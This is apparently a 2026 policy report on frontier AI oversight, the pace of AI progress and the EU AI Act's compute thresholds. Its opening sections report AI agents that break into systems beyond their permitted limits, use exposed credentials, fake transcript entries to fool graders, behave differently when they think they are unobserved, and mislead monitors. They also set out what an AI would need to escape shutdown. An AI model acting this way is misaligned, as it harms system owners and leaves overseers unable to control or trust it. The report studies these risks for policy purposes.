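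AISI had similar problems in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI describes two such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, including the use of an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. AISI thinks one possible cause was that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Better instructions would probably prevent some such incidents, but they would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents understood the limits and ignored them.

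### Why oversight is getting harder

Developers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought to find out what it is doing and why. This works only while the text reflects the model's behaviour, and training can stop it from doing so. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model could learn to take fewer shortcuts, or to take just as many without mentioning them. The developer would see the same improvement in both cases. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which should make this less likely.

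A chain of thought can also mislead without any such penalty. Anthropic ran a new monitor for sabotage and extreme recklessness on the records of its incidents. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, did catch it.

Some of the July agents faked transcript entries so that they appeared to run one command but ran another. METR found such entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader, not people. The same trick could still deceive an investigator, and METR says it may have missed more sophisticated cases.

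Testing a model before release has a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. If a model's answers depend on who it expects to see them, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

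A model may also behave worse when it thinks its environment is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the PyPI incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test cannot show whether they would be more careful with real systems or would mistake real systems for simulations, as Mythos 5 appeared to do.

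The amount of material also makes oversight difficult. Anthropic's first automated scan of its 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which was too many for any team of people to read, so Claude reviewed them. Developers increasingly depend on one model to check another, and they could miss a blind spot that both models share.

### From incident to catastrophe

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, described one path to catastrophe in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training rewards models for what people can measure, which is not always what people want. As AI systems take over more of society's work, people could gradually lose the ability to correct them. Anthropic calls its own incidents serious but draws a more limited conclusion from them, pointing out that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given.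 It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Christiano and Anthropic could both be right. Christiano was writing about a future in which people depend far more on AI systems, while Anthropic was assessing four incidents that had already happened. But the gap between what training measures and what people want is already visible in the July attack, and OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems while doing what seems to have been ordinary web research. Anthropic's tests before release also did not reveal how misaligned Mythos 5 was. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Even if only one run in a thousand went wrong, a million runs would lead to about a thousand incidents. In July, a small minority of the agents was enough to break into Hugging Face.

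An incident like July's could become irreversible if the damage were permanent or if people lost the ability to stop the agents. Permanent damage would take a smaller departure from what happened in July. RubyGems, PyPI and Hugging Face all supply software or models to users in many countries, much as the accounting program M.E.Doc supplied the firms that NotPetya hit. If the package that Mythos 5 published had copied itself from machine to machine and destroyed data, switching off the model would not have stopped the package. The model had no obvious reason to write such a package, because destroying data would not have helped with its exercise. But Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records during a test, and the same carelessness in a hospital or a power company's control room could kill people.

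It would take much more for people to lose the ability to stop the agents. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their work by shutting them down. To survive a shutdown, a model would need a copy of its weights somewhere else, computers to run it on, a way to pay for them, and the skill to stay hidden when people searched for it. A takeover would require still more, because governments can cut off electricity and network connections. None of the 2026 incidents shows that a model could do all this.

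Some of the pieces have appeared separately, though. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free workaround. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Money, access and time help with almost any task, so a model could accumulate them without having power as a goal.

Open-weight models already meet the first condition, since copies of their weights are on computers all over the world. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. Whoever runs a copy can still switch it off, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI, which has a security team and monitoring tools, took eleven days to notice after the first messages appeared on the July board.

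## Why model progress can outpace safety rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and a stronger successor followed about ten weeks after that. Whether rules fall behind depends on how long it takes before a regulator can act on the first evidence of a danger, compared with how long models take to become much more capable.

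### How long a rule takes

A rule on model safety usually needs evidence of a danger, a test for it, an agreed threshold, an adopted text, a start date and enforcement powers. The AI Act took more than five years to get through these steps.

| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered | The proposal of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models" | 26 months |
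| Test and threshold agreed | In December 2023 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled on training compute of 10^25 operations | 6 months |
| Text adopted | The Act passed its final votes and entered into force on 1 August 2024 | 8 months |
| Duty applied | Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025 | 12 months |
| Power usable | The Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026 | 12 months |

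The negotiators saved time by using training compute as the test, because providers can calculate it themselves and nobody had to build a new test. Tests of what a model can do take longer. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the models were out of date before the results appeared. Experts began drafting the Code of Practice, which sets out the details of the duties, in autumn 2024 and finished it about three weeks before the duties began.

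The EU would not have to repeat the original lawmaking process for every new danger. Providers already have a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can cover a danger that nobody foresaw in 2023. Amendments can also be quicker than the original law. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from its proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force. However, it mostly gave companies more time, which is probably easier to agree on than a new duty.

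### How fast models change

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. But release dates are a poor measure of progress because some new models are mainly cheaper or faster versions of existing ones.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a way to compare AI models over time. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to do the work itself. The researchers found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

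Growth has since become faster. METR's data from 2026 show horizons rising about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

If model ability doubles every d months and officials revise a rule every r months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(r/d) between revisions. Revising a public rule every six months would be very fast. Enforcement of the AI Act for general-purpose models starts two years after the Act entered into force.

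| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (2026 rate) | 3.2 times | About 100 times |
| 7 months (earlier rate) | 1.8 times | About 11 times |

Suppose officials write a rule when the best models can complete one-hour tasks. At the 2026 rate, models would manage tasks of about three hours when the rule was revised six months later. After two years they would manage tasks of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The gap would be larger if the officials had relied on evidence that was already six months old, because task length would already have tripled before they wrote the rule.

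The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A model that can complete much longer tasks may add little to the risk of a biological attack if laboratory skill is still the main obstacle, whereas a small improvement could remove the last obstacle to breaking into a network.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate models' horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, in real work. He compared horizons derived from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that models completed 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam attributes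 this gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier.

His comparison is a good reason not to read the hundredfold figure as a forecast for ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which resemble benchmark tasks in some ways. An agent either gains control of a system or does not, and an attacker who can easily try again doesn't need an 80% success rate.

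### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The doubling time could shrink further if models do more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Evidence of this appeared from inside three of the leading developers in autumn 2026.

In the most detailed outside study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

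The published case relies mainly on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The score is measured in index points rather than task lengths, so the faster rise does not translate directly into a shorter doubling time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

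METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but it has no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers go faster. METR saw this material, so its overall judgement deserves more weight than the published figures alone would support. A regulator with only those figures could not rule out that the speed-up was just 10%.

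A regulator who looked only at released models might have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise steady pace. That pattern no longer fits once METR's data on unreleased models are included.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

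These figures measure how much work agents can do, not how much sooner OpenAI gets a better model. If agents did half the work on a project instantly and people did the other half at the usual speed, the project would still take half as long as before. In an earlier report with the same main title, from September, OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks. It found that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that an AI classifier judged successful had needed at least one human intervention.

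By contrast, Google's October 2026 safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no clear speed-up in the whole process of developing a model. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in a *Financial Times* interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their fast release schedule, though Faisal notes that he did not say the process runs by itself. The October finding and the November remark could both be accurate, since three of the four models came out after Argon, and AI can help a great deal with parts of a project without making the whole much faster. But companies have reason to play down acceleration in a safety report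 and to play it up in an interview about new products.

Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but the evidence does not show that the pace of progress has doubled across the industry. Even the lower estimates matter to regulators, because growth at the 2026 rate is already much too fast for rules revised every two years to keep up.

### Competition and company secrets

A company that delays a model for further tests loses customers and revenue, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model. If its rivals carry on, the delay may not reduce the danger much. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that competition keeps pushing companies to hurry and that new developments quickly become old.

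Developers also know about their models long before officials do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

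The small difference between "below two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic had set one of its warning thresholds in this range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report had no way to know how close the judgment about this threshold was.

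### Tests that run out and dangers that are hard to prove

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. It can then no longer show which model is stronger or how much stronger the next one is. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Building them is slow and expensive. If three experts each attempt a 40-hour task to establish how long it takes, METR needs 120 hours of skilled work for that one task.

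By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities models need for AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar problem with Zero Energy, its hardest network test, because GPT-6.2 Astra now succeeds in every run. The test can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, but unless the institute adds active defenders, it can't measure how much better the next leading model is.

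Even a good test may not prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

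METR accepted the conclusion largely on evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An official who has to decide before release cannot use this kind of evidence. A lack of reported harm is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model is safe or that nobody has yet misused it successfully.

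In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time the harms are clear, because so many people depend on it. An open-weight model can become hard to change on the day of its release, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The case for slowing down

Regulators can try to make rules faster, but some of the people who build frontier models want to slow model progress. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He pointed out that models could hardly write a usable line of code four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the biggest AI developers.

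In September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which calls for a pause so that safety research can catch up. His first concern, according to Brinsa, was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki is particularly worried about monitoring because models are getting better at manipulating their own written reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says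 no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he expects the pace of future progress to depend more on confidence in monitoring than on capability.

Growth between revisions depends only on the ratio r/d, so halving the speed of progress has the same effect as revising the rule twice as often. With a doubling time of 7.2 months instead of 3.6, ability would grow tenfold in two years instead of a hundredfold. Developers would have to slow to a quarter of their present pace to achieve the same effect as moving from two-year to six-month revisions. Faster revision looks easier, provided the evidence and tests can keep up.

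Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She called for pacing the development of frontier models because they could disrupt society, and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also said she would bring the leading labs together to discuss how to do it.

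### Objections to a slowdown

When a company restricts work on one model, it can move computing power to others. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and confined it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the reduction, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI had meant to make work on Astra safer, not to slow its research as a whole. Still, the shift suggests that slowing one model at a time would have little effect on a company's overall pace.

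A slowdown would also have to include rivals. If only the makers of closed models paused for six months, open-weight developers could close much of their four-to-seven-month gap on cyber tasks, and defenders would lose their head start.

One reason OpenAI gives for continuing is that automated researchers could work on alignment, secure critical infrastructure and help defend against dangerous agents. A pause might therefore delay protection as well as danger. But the company admits that safety work may not keep pace with capability, and says it will slow or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. At the 2026 growth rate, the length of tasks that models can complete increases by about 10% in that time.

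Some critics doubt the motives of executives who call for restraint while their companies keep releasing models. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei, from January, as partly "a positioning statement". A slowdown could protect the companies already in front, which is a reason for others to set its terms, but that benefit does not show whether the executives' warnings are right. Naam's evidence challenges the warnings more directly, because if models are improving slowly at real work, there is more time to write rules than the benchmarks suggest.

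### The Commission's reply

In the week of von der Leyen's speech, a Commission spokesperson told a journalist who asked about Amodei's proposal that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reported in Tech Policy Press. The Commission later told the publication that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

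This is a fair reply to the view that each new ability needs a new law. A broad duty still applies as models improve, and the Commission can enforce it now. But the duty applies to risks, and the Act does not limit how fast a provider may improve its models. Von der Leyen's plan to discuss pacing with the labs therefore goes beyond what the spokesperson defended.

A broad duty also does not remove the slow work of gathering evidence and building tests for each new ability. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs, but wants it to give the AI Office more political backing, money and technical expertise. The Office's 36-person evaluation unit has to keep up with companies that have AI agents working alongside their researchers. By August, OpenAI's agents were doing about three days of work for every day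 its researchers worked.

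## The training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act's presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations depends only on a calculation of training compute, whereas most thresholds for frontier models depend on judgements of what a model can do or how much harm it might cause. Articles 51 and 52 set out the presumption and how providers can contest it.

### The presumption and the two-week notice

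Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but a model trained with fewer can have them too. For example, a model that matched the best in the world after 8 × 10^24 operations would be in the class, and its provider would have the extra duties.

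The Commission might not find out about the smaller model, though. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat crossing a compute threshold as the only event that currently obliges a provider to notify the Commission. The provider of the smaller model would have to work out for itself that the duties applied.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then, possibly months before anyone can test the finished model. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over the threshold. The notice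 must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider reached it. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify.

### The right to rebut

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results that put the model well behind the leading models. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

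This argument should get easier to make for models just above the threshold as the leading models improve, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. However, the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class. Hacker and colleagues would exempt a model with near-perfect guardrails, but the Commission replies that such a model still poses the risks and its provider still has to manage them. The Commission's position seems safer, since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and jailbreaks have defeated those on the best-defended closed models.

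### Designating smaller models

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, input and output types, autonomy, benchmark results and user numbers. The provider's extra duties begin when it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

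The Commission can designate a general-purpose model regardless of its training compute, which makes designation the Act's main remedy when the threshold misses a dangerous model. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and it cannot designate models that are not general-purpose.

### Changing the figure

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is far quicker to adopt than a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period.

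The Commission has not yet used its power to change the figure. The July 2026 amendments did not change it either, according to the EU AI Act website's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, whose editors checked Article 51 against the consolidated text. No one appears to have publicly proposed a new number, although Hacker and colleagues describe the threshold as "already under scrutiny for revision". In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

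It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, including some whose models are nowhere near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. The first reason matters more if a regulator wants to cover only the leading few models, and the second if it is worried about a particular dangerous ability.

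### How to count the operations

Providers must add up the compute from every stage that improves the model, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 training examples and keeps ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

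One way for the provider to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

The other method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

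Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The Commission takes the formula from a 2020 paper whose first author was Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer.

Two open-weight models from 2024 fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold. Both are now far behind the frontier, but their developers published the numbers needed to apply the formula.

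| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the training-compute calculation includes only those 37 billion. Using the total would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

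In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed the Llama model on most benchmarks, despite using less than a tenth of the training compute. Of the two, the AI Act's presumption would apply only to the Llama model.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. The Commission counts such a company as the provider of a new model if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company has to notify the Commission. If the company cannot find out or estimate the training compute of an original with systemic risk, the threshold for the extra training is a third of 10^25 operations, about 3.3 × 10^24.

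For Llama 3.1 405B, the one-third threshold for becoming a provider is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, which is more than enough to stop it refusing dangerous requests, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. Someone who did this would not become a provider under the rule, even if they removed every safeguard.

The Commission admits that few modifications now meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". It reasons that the original provider can't be expected to foresee the effects of a very large modification. By implication, the original provider should foresee the effects of small ones, including the removal of safeguards, and take them into account before releasing the weights. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but if the original provider misjudges those effects, nobody has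 a duty to assess the modified model. One of the Joint Research Centre's studies explores the alternative of treating a modified model as new when its behaviour has changed enough.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator can know the compute figure before the model exists. Capability tests require a model, and by the time there is one to test, the company has spent its money and wants to release it. The compute figure is also easy to calculate, because a provider needs only its own records and some brief arithmetic.

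Compute is also hard to dispute. Two experts can disagree about whether a model gives serious help to a would-be attacker, but they should calculate roughly the same compute from the same chip records. This advantage is weaker near the threshold, where the 30% margin matters, because a reported 8 × 10^24 operations could actually be just over 10^25. It is also limited to people who can see the records. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

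Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the law took effect, and calls 10^25 operations an initial threshold. In 2023 compute was a good approximation, because the most capable models were generally those trained with the most compute.

### What sixfold efficiency gains do to the line

Developers keep getting more ability out of each operation through better data, model designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that ability per operation grows about sixfold a year through these gains. If that rate holds, a level of ability that initially takes 10^25 operations to reach will take 10^25 / 6^t operations after t years.

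| Years elapsed | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with one thirty-sixth of the compute. After a little more than two and a half years, the requirement would drop below 10^23 operations, the level above which the Commission normally considers a language model to be general-purpose. On this estimate, a model as capable as those the negotiators had in mind in December 2023 could now fall below both thresholds.

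The sixfold figure is a quite uncertain average, and some efficiency gains may appear only in very large training runs, so a small developer could not rely on all of them. The AI Act also compares models with today's most advanced models, so one that only equals the best of 2023 no longer has high-impact capabilities under the Act, but it is no less able to do harm. If the 2023 models were capable enough to justify extra duties for safety reasons, a model that matches them with less training compute is a concern wherever it ranks today.

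### The 10^26 line in American state laws

The Act's relative definition depends on how much compute it takes to reach the current frontier. Companies usually keep this secret, but on 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many took "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. "Most" allows for exceptions, and another user suggests that the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10^26.

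The disclosure is awkward for American states that define frontier models by training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. A model below that threshold is outside California's frontier rules, however capable it is. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in California.

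Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models and that it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

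David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his warning that the costs would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison, since Anthropic advanced the frontier with far less than 10^27. The worry about small companies is more persuasive, because 10^25 operations will keep getting cheaper. Lawmakers can address it by adding a company-size test, as California does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, such a test would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

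The advantage of the EU's lower threshold is temporary, because efficiency gains of sixfold a year make up a tenfold difference in about 15 months. Kaplan's statement does not show how many of the 2026 models were above 10^25 operations. If "considerably less" means a tenth or less in some cases, those models also fall outside the EU's presumption.

### Distillation and computing at the time of use

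A developer can also save compute by distillation, which trains a "student" model on answers that a stronger "teacher" model has already worked out. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's provider counts the operations the teacher used to generate private training data, but not the operations used to train the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model took 10^26 operations to train and uses 400 billion parameters per token. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with it, at about two operations per parameter for each token, takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including the teacher's trillion, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The student's official total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold.

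The Commission had good reason to exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. Otherwise a weak model built for a phone would exceed the threshold because it had learned from a strong one. But the exclusion makes the compute count a worse measure of a student's capability the more the student learned from its teacher. A company that distils its own model may still have duties for the student, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, but a rival that trains on the same outputs starts its count from zero.

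The threshold also ignores computing done after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. OpenAI demonstrated this in September 2024, after the EU had set the threshold, with o1, whose scores rose as the company let it reason for longer.

This extra computing is tiny next to training. DeepSeek-V3 uses roughly 7.4 × 10^16 operations to write a million tokens, and its training used about 44 million times as many. A user could therefore run a model a hundred times longer on a problem, and the extra computing would still be far below a threshold even if the law counted it. The same model may be harmless when it uses little computing on a task and dangerous when it uses a lot, and a single number fixed during training can't distinguish the two. Annex XIII helps a little, because the Commission can consider a model's autonomy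 and the tools it can use.

### ESM3, a protein model below the line

Compute is a particularly poor guide to the risk from specialised models, which can be very good at one dangerous task after relatively little training. ESM3, released in 2024 by the American company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for making medicines and vaccines, and might also help someone design a more harmful pathogen.

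*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It calls on the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, which would oblige its provider to assess and reduce these dangers, probably by restricting access.

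ESM3 comes in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, while the company offers the 7-billion and 98-billion versions only through an online service with safety filters. For the smallest version, the Commission's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, using the figure of 771 billion tokens from Qureshi and colleagues. Their training total of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for that version therefore can't be right, and it fits the 98-billion version much better. Even the largest version is at about a tenth of the 10^25 operations that trigger the presumption of systemic risk, and the downloadable version would not reach 10^23.

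The Commission could designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk despite its low training compute, but it would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is expected to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 does none of these, and the guidelines exclude models that can only do a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling weather or physical systems.

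Qureshi and colleagues have two good arguments from the Act. A recital states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data in the usual way, should count as general. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission should consider, which suggests the drafters did not mean to cover only chatbots. Since the guidelines allow for exceptions, the Commission could treat ESM3 as one without rewriting them.

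The case is still difficult. Annex XIII could refer to a chatbot that also handles genetic sequences, and designing many kinds of protein is a narrower skill than "a wide range of distinct tasks" suggests. The Commission would also have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is plausible only in protein design. The evidence of danger is also thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real risk.

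If the Commission designated ESM3 anyway, EvolutionaryScale would have a fair chance of overturning the decision in court. Qureshi and colleagues favour combining designation with new guidelines that recognise generality within a field such as biology. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it would also settle the legal question for other protein models.

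## Measuring capability, hazard and reach instead of compute

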